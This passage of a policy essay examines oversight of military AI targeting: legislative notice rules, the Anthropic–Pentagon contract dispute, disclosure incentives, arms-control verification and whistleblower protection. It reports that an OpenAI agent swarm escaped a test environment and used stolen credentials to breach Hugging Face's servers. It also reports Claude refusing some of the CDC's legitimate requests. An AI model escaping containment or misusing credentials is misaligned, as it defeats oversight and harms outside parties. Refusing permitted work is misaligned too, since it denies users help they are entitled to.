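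By early December the threat to the travel budget had apparently not produced the report. The committee's provision could not take effect until both chambers agreed on a bill and the president signed it. An earlier version of the penalty, in the defence act passed in December 2025, withheld a quarter of the travel budget to obtain unedited video of American strikes on boats near Latin America, but six months later the Senate committee was still asking for the footage.

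Cutting travel is a mild penalty for a department that may expect the report to do it much more damage. Congress could instead withhold money from the targeting programme, but many members who want the findings also want the programme. Even if the committee received the file, its members could not tell the public about the classified parts. The file also might not explain AI's role, since Airwars found no American assessment of civilian harm that examined the technology used to choose the target.

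### Notifying a legislature within 72 hours

The senators asked about a strike after it had happened. Malik and colleagues want legislatures to hear about autonomous operations much earlier, without having to ask. Their proposal covers offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure, if software can start them without a person approving each attack. It excludes purely defensive tools.

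Within 72 hours of authorising such a deployment, the government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information. In the notice, the government would confirm that officials had established who deployed the system and who commanded it, and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the underlying classified evidence. The committee would later publish a redacted finding.

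A government could easily satisfy this rule with a form that contained no useful information, so the committee could question, in closed session, the technical staff who had reviewed the deployment. Malik and colleagues reason that a false written notice is easy to write, whereas several people would struggle to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. They admit that nobody has tested this reasoning on committees that handle secrets, and that legislators tend to avoid laborious inspection and wait for someone else to raise an alarm. A dated notice might help, because the committee would know when to look and what to ask about. If the government sent no notice, that failure would trigger a separate duty to report.

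The larger obstacle is legal. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these committees access to secrets often exclude particular operations still under way. India's defence committee has no statutory right to classified operational briefings. Most countries, including those whose committees look strongest, would therefore have to change the law.

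American law already requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees in writing about sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, although the Pentagon does not have to publish anything.

The proposal would miss most of the conduct described in earlier sections. Because a person formally approves each target that Maven recommends, the software does not start attacks by itself and would not trigger a notice. To cover decision support, a law would have to require notice whenever the military adopts or substantially changes a targeting system, even if a person makes the final decision.

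### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Companies can set conditions on how governments use their models, and a dispute over such conditions became public in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

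That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions or designate it a "supply chain risk", which bars a supplier from sensitive defence systems.

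Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave technical and political reasons for refusing. The company did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also believed that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the military, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

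The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its product may support. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war. He also said that its leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them to request an exception to a limit, and that having to do so would be a serious handicap in an emergency. He objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

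On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract wording.

Two courts have since ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one designation and blocked the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. But Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, so her ruling did not oblige it to accept Anthropic's limits.

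On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law defines risk more broadly and, as the majority read it, requires no bad motive. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

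On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon was replacing Anthropic while the case continued, and Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the change was almost complete for classified work.

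The lawsuits also forced some disclosure. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic* in July that emails between Amodei and Michael had become public. The emails show what each side wanted from the contract, but not what the military did with Claude.

### What a limit is worth when the company cannot see the use

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over limits that it had no means of enforcing. The California court called these limits "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government's version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, and the Pentagon held these scores. They might have revealed a violation, but Anthropic had no access to them.

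Such a limit can still matter to people inside the military. An officer or government lawyer who knows that the contract forbids a use has a reason to object to it, and contractors such as Palantir also had to accept the terms. If a violation became known in some other way, the contract would make it harder to present as normal practice. In the formal models, a contractual limit can raise the moral cost of a violation (m) and the reputational cost of exposure (C), but it does almost nothing to make violations observable.

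Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, which limits its use even when no one is monitoring it. But a model may also refuse legitimate requests. This happened in 2025 when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's legitimate requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model given only a list of coordinates also has no good way to distinguish an exercise from an attack, or to determine whether a person will check its answer. The Pentagon's fear that a model will refuse requests in the middle of an operation is reasonable.

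A contract could instead let an inspector with a security clearance, employed by neither side, read the risk scores and a sample of the requests. The inspector would tell the company only whether the military had kept to the terms. This would meet the objection that a company might interfere with operations, since the company would learn nothing until later, when it could no longer stop them. It would also make violations of the limit partly observable, which neither side's position in the dispute did.

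### The terms that rivals accepted

Hours after the break with Anthropic, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. According to the excerpts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes but may not let them independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added in early March that the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

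OpenAI's limits cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but its limit on weapons depends on the government's rules. Pentagon policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change that policy without asking OpenAI. Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same regardless of Pentagon policy.

OpenAI's terms may make violations easier to observe than Anthropic's. The company said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearances. If those staff can see how the military uses the models, they could notice a violation that Anthropic would have missed. In an internal memo that the California court describes, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion is weak evidence. But OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract, and they do not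 show how much its staff can see or what happens if they object.

Less is public about the Pentagon's agreements with other AI companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the Pentagon's many other suppliers had ever raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems in February. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April with wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but with no right to veto lawful operations. Without the full texts, outsiders cannot compare what each company conceded.

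### Why honest users can end up worse off

Anthropic stated its limits openly and lost the contract, while suppliers that kept quiet or accepted broader terms gained business. Experiments have found a milder penalty for people who disclose their own use of AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, that compared trust in people who said they had used AI for a task with trust in people who said nothing about it. Disclosure lowered students' trust in a professor who used AI to help with grading by about 16%, investors' trust in a firm that used it in advertising by 18%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who used it by 20%.

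Schilke and Reimann argue that people who disclose their use of AI lose trust because it seems illegitimate to others, who expect a person to do such work. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the penalty, which was about the same whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The penalty was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought it accurate, but it did not disappear. People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI.

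So a silent user gambles on not being found out. Suppose that admitting AI use costs 16 points of trust, as in the grading experiment, and that exposure by someone else costs 24. (The second number is invented.) Let p be the chance of exposure. Silence then costs 24p on average, and honesty pays only if

24p > 16

or if p is above two thirds. The hidden text at ICML caught roughly 18% of violators. At that rate, silence would cost about 4 points and honesty 16. A fine for concealment would have to be worth another 65 points to make the two equal.

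In theory, if outsiders can check claims about conduct, those who behave well will disclose what they do, and those who stay silent will be suspected of behaving badly. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if buyers can check sellers' claims, the seller with the best product will reveal its quality, then the next best will, and so on until buyers assume the worst of anyone who says nothing. By the same reasoning, an army that examined every target carefully would publish the evidence, and rivals that published nothing would come under suspicion. The argument fails if outsiders cannot check the claims, because a careless army can make the same announcement as a careful one.

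Unlike the professors and designers in these experiments, armed forces often boast about AI. CENTCOM advertised its AI tools during the war on Iran but would not discuss AI's role at Minab. Armed forces seem to disclose AI use when it suggests strength, but not when it might explain a mistake. The experiments probably apply more to the second situation, although nobody has tested them on governments.

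### Who pays for mistakes

Companies have a reason to discover their own errors that armed forces partly lack. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, argues that a firm that adopts a bad AI tool loses customers or faces lawsuits. When an army does so, taxpayers bear the financial loss and civilians on the battlefield suffer the worst of the harm. Those civilians cannot switch to a competitor as customers can, and doctrines such as the state secrets privilege, which lets the American government keep evidence out of court, make it hard for them to sue.

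Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point but writes in a personal capacity, adds that the harm may not break any rule. The law requires weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage separately for each strike. He says Israel's systems raised the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Even if every target was lawful, each one created another occasion on which the law permitted some civilian deaths. A report on a single strike would not show the increase, so useful disclosure would have to include totals.

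The contrast with companies is only partial, because militaries also suffer from their own mistakes and companies also harm others. Striking the wrong target wastes a missile, can kill an army's own soldiers and may turn allies against a war. A factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream, but anyone there can test the water. The Pentagon, however, keeps parts of its AI strategy in classified annexes, and outsiders do not know how often its targeting software is wrong.

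### Where disclosure has worked

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example of disclosure in arms control. Its members must declare their stocks and production sites in a common format, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Syria hid part of its programme despite inspection, but the inspections identified specific gaps in its declaration that the OPCW could question.

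The United Nations asks governments to report their imports and exports of tanks, aircraft and other major weapons each year to its Register of Conventional Arms. The reports are comparable, but they are voluntary, nobody verifies them, and a government that stops reporting faces almost no consequences. More than 120 states reported in the register's peak years, but participation later fell to well under half that number.

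Compulsory reporting would help with the trust penalty for disclosure that Schilke and Reimann found, even though it would not make people trust AI users more. If every army had to report, an honest one would no longer look worse than a rival just because the rival stayed silent. A common format would prevent governments from reporting only flattering figures, such as the number of strikes without the number of rejected targets. Someone outside the reporting organisation would also have to check the reports, or a careless army would copy a careful one's answers.

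Part of such a system exists for American air strikes. Since 2018 the law has required the Pentagon to report every year on civilian casualties from its operations. Congress could require these reports to also state whether software recommended each target, how often officers rejected its recommendations and how old its data were. The Pentagon would first have to record which software supported each strike. An inspector general or a congressional committee could then check a random sample of the reported details against the sealed logs.

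## Whistleblowers and leaks

An inspector general can check strike records only if the military has kept them and the law gives the inspector access. Otherwise, someone who was there may be the only source. Insiders supplied much of what outsiders know about AI in targeting, from the officers who described Lavender to the officials who talked to reporters about Minab. But outsiders cannot choose when insiders talk or what they talk about, and employers can punish insiders severely for talking.

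### Citizens as inspectors

The physicist and disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, wanted to make such disclosures a regular part of arms control. He thought technical verification that was 90% to 95% effective was generally acceptable for other weapons but not for a ban on all nuclear weapons, because a state that hid even a few could blackmail the rest. He therefore proposed giving citizens a legal right and duty to report their own government's violations to an international authority. The treaty would require every member to write this into national law, so that reporting a secret arsenal to that authority would no longer be treason.

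The idea dates from the 1950s, and some of its early supporters went further. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who drafted a plan for a stronger United Nations, wanted to pay informants, give them and their families asylum, and forbid governments to punish them. In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars. The accused government would pay it and get it back if the information was wrong. Lewis Bohn, another early advocate, wanted to make it a crime to keep a violation secret. Rotblat was wary of rewards because they might encourage false reports.

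He took some confidence from a 1958 poll in six democracies. Clear majorities favoured a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half of respondents in each country said they would report such attempts themselves. Scientists and engineers, who would be the most likely to know, were more willing (84%) than everyone else (69%). But respondents risked nothing by telling a pollster they would inform on their government, and the question concerned an imaginary treaty under which informing would be legal.

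Rotblat expected citizens' reports to work better for nuclear weapons than for other weapons, for two reasons. A hidden arsenal needs complex facilities and many specialists, any of whom might talk. People also associate nuclear war with the end of civilisation, which gives them a strong motive to report. Neither reason applies well to AI in targeting. An officer can approve recommendations without reading them and without anyone's help, and colleagues who notice may think the officer is just busy and cutting corners.

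He also wanted organisations of scientists to watch for indirect signs of a secret programme, such as a specialist changing jobs or no longer publishing, or an institute hiring more young engineers than its declared work required. Such signs could point to a secret AI laboratory, but they would not show how a headquarters uses software it already has. Bansak (2012) describes a later proposal to use sensors in people's phones to help detect treaty violations. It has the same limitation, because a phone might register an explosion but not what an officer saw on a screen beforehand.

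Loyalty was the obstacle that worried Rotblat most. Informing on one's country or colleagues carries a stigma, which governments reinforce with criminal law. He mentions the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom the authorities exiled, and Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed information about Israel's nuclear programme and received a long prison sentence. He hoped that people would come to put loyalty to mankind above loyalty to the nation.

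Vanunu's case also shows why a state may suffer little from a disclosure. The United States was the government best placed to punish Israel, but its officials already knew of the weapon and had agreed to keep it hidden, though a leak could still embarrass them. Disclosure also does not necessarily eliminate a weapon. Vil Mirzayanov revealed secret Soviet and Russian work on nerve agents, but in 2018 someone still had a Soviet-designed agent and put it on Sergei Skripal's door handle.

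### How exposure grows with the number who know

Rotblat's point about specialists can be put as a formula. Let n be the number of people who know of a violation, and q the chance that any one of them exposes it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses invented values of q.

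| People who know | q = 0.5% | q = 2% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 33.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 63.6% | 92.3% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 98.2% | Over 99.9% |

A secret can be hard to keep if enough people know it, even if each is very unlikely to talk. In the first formal model, a 12% chance of establishing AI's role was roughly enough to deter a violation. If insiders were the only source and each had a 2% chance of talking (q), seven people who knew would be enough. The model of repeated dealings required a chance of about 41%, or 27 people.

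These numbers are probably too optimistic. Only people who understand what is going on and can convince others of it should count towards n. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but no defector exposed it for most of two decades. If each of 30,000 people had had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in that time, exposure would have been practically certain. Either very few of them knew enough, or q was far smaller than one in a thousand.

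People in the same organisation also do not decide independently whether to talk. Suppose that a headquarters is equally likely to have an open climate, in which q is 4%, or a fearful one, in which nobody ever talks. The average is still 2%, but with 100 people who know, the chance of exposure is only about 49%, compared with 87% if each had an independent 2% chance of talking. Adding more people hardly raises the chance of exposure, because in the fearful headquarters they would all keep quiet. An employer that frightens its staff therefore protects its secrets better than one that only limits how many people know.

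### When software replaces the people who know

AI can directly reduce n, the number of people who could expose a violation. Suppose five people with software now do the target preparation that 50 analysts used to do. If q, each person's chance of exposing a violation, stays at 2%, the chance that someone does falls from about 64% to under 10%. Restoring the old figure would require q to rise about ninefold, to roughly 18%.

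It is hard to say which way q would move. A commander who needs only five people can choose the most loyal. A leak inquiry with five suspects is also much easier than one with 50, so each person takes a greater risk by talking. But someone in a small group cannot leave it to a colleague to speak up. The software also replaces some of the most likely witnesses, the subordinates who might have refused an order.

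A leader who privately asks a model for advice may leave no witness. When n is zero, the chance of exposure by an insider is zero, whatever the value of q. Someone who designs a weapon with an open-weight model instead of an experienced colleague likewise avoids a witness who might have gone to the police.

AI also involves new people, including the engineers who install the software, the contractors who maintain it and, in some arrangements, staff of the company that made the model. Many of them know how a system works but not what its users do with it, as Anthropic found in the war on Iran. They add to the number of potential whistleblowers only if they can also see how the system is used, as OpenAI's staff with security clearances perhaps can.

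Each remaining insider may also have more to reveal. An analyst in a large department could describe only the targets they had handled, while someone with access to a log could copy the record of thousands of approvals and rejections. So AI may make leaks rarer but more informative, provided that the military keeps such a log and the insider can access it.

### Protests and warnings at AI companies

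Employees of an AI company can also object to work they already know about. Google's employees did so in 2018, and the company gave up its part in Project Maven. This had little effect on the programme, since Palantir took over and the military came to use Maven far more widely. The effect on Google may not have lasted, given its reported agreement with the Pentagon this April for classified work. The protest made it harder for one supplier to do the work, but the Pentagon could find another whose staff were less likely to object.

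In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the demand.

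OpenAI has also fired people for leaking. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo reported two such cases in 2024 and said it was unclear what the two researchers had leaked.

A larger dispute followed in 2026. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On 9 October the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

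According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. According to press reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages enabled in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes the suspected violation as a leak of model designs.

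The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

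Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right. A company has good reason to protect its model designs, and disappearing messages look suspicious to an employer that fears a leak. But disappearing messages are also a common privacy setting, and the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI sincerely enforced its secrecy rules against people whose outside contacts were useful for safety.

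None of the three is known to have exposed a hidden violation, so the case is weak evidence on whether leaks work. It is more relevant to q, the chance that any one person talks. If colleagues conclude that they can lose their jobs for contact with outside experts, q falls for all of them at once. In a group of 50, a fall in q from 2% to 1% would reduce the chance of exposure from about 64% to 40%.

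Earlier warnings inside OpenAI had not worked very well. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to the company on 29 October. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. When a member of Congress asked about the incident in the summer, OpenAI's reply did not mention these warnings. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

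### What the law protects

The United States has no single law that protects whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only by government employees. Laws for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and warnings about AI rarely qualify. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct.

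California's SB 53, a state law on AI safety, covers some warnings about risks even when no law has been broken. But the risk has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who learned that officers were approving targets without reviewing them would have to argue that this could cause a disaster on that scale, though it might usually cause a few deaths at a time.

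The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to people who work on AI in private companies and report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed and could report it inside or outside the company. A clause in their contract could not force them into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with contractors included.

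In August both versions were still proposals, though Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill offered the best chance of a vote. In mid-September, three other AI bills had no timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Congress could also weaken protection in the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

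Laws against retaliation can help only if employees can show why they were fired. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that coworkers notice this.

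The gap in protection is widest for classified work, where most violations of a norm on military AI would happen. A law against unfair dismissal does not permit anyone to reveal secrets, and the right to get a job back will not much reassure someone who faces prison. The officers who approve targets do not work for AI companies in any case. They could in theory go to a legislative committee, but the legal limits that Malik and colleagues describe might keep the committee from hearing them.

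The European Union has a whistleblower directive and a reporting channel for AI, but the AI Act exempts military systems, so someone who reported a targeting system would have trouble pointing to a breach of the act. Rotblat's proposal would have addressed this gap by making the disclosure itself lawful. No government has offered anything similar for military AI.

### Partial stories and false reports

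Insiders have their own interests and choose what to reveal. The unnamed officials who gave conflicting accounts of AI's role in the Minab strike may all have been honest, but each account protected somebody. Governments leak too, as when American officials leaked favourable details of the drone programme.

Many disclosures are also too vague to check. Platformer complained in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the whistleblowers behind the 2024 letter called their company reckless without offering many details. The details that would make a claim convincing are usually the ones that a confidentiality agreement or a secrecy law forbids insiders to disclose. A general warning, such as the one from an Anthropic researcher that led American lawmakers to call for new AI rules in September 2026, can draw attention to a danger but cannot establish what a system did in a particular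 strike.

Rotblat worried about trivial reports and hoaxes, which would multiply if a whole population had a duty to report. If one adult in 100,000 sent in a false report each year, a country with 50 million adults would produce 500. A government that wanted to cheat might send false reports itself to discredit the system. Rotblat suggested ignoring anonymous reports, investigating the people who made named ones, and punishing deliberate lies. But ignoring anonymous reports would silence many of the people with the most to lose. It would be safer to let the receiving body know the informant's name and keep it from everyone else. Sealed logs would also help, because they make it possible to authenticate a leaked entry.

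### A burden on open societies

Leaks come more easily from countries with a free press and independent courts. Rotblat accepted the general view that citizens' reports would probably not work in countries with little respect for individual liberty. He hoped that a treaty would help by placing monitoring offices inside those countries, and he pointed out that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. Iraq's treatment of inspectors in the 1990s gives some reason to doubt that such offices would help.

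Suppose two rivals, one open and one closed, break a norm equally often, and 50 people know of each violation. If each person's chance of exposing it, q, is 2% in the open country and 0.1% in the closed one, insiders expose about 64% of the open country's violations and 5% of the closed country's. The open country then appears to break the norm about 13 times as often. Its government may conclude that the norm constrains only itself, and its domestic critics will have much more evidence to cite than its rival's critics.

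However, an absence of leaks is better evidence of good behaviour in an open country than in a closed one. If outsiders start with a 50% suspicion that each country is breaking the norm, and no insider has come forward in either, their suspicion should fall to about 27% for the open country but only to 49% for the closed one. A government that protects its whistleblowers can therefore reassure a rival in a way that a secretive one cannot, which may help if it wants the rival to hold back. This reassurance would be much weaker if software had reduced the number of people who know about a violation from 50 to five, because the absence of leaks in the open country would then lower suspicion only to about 47%.
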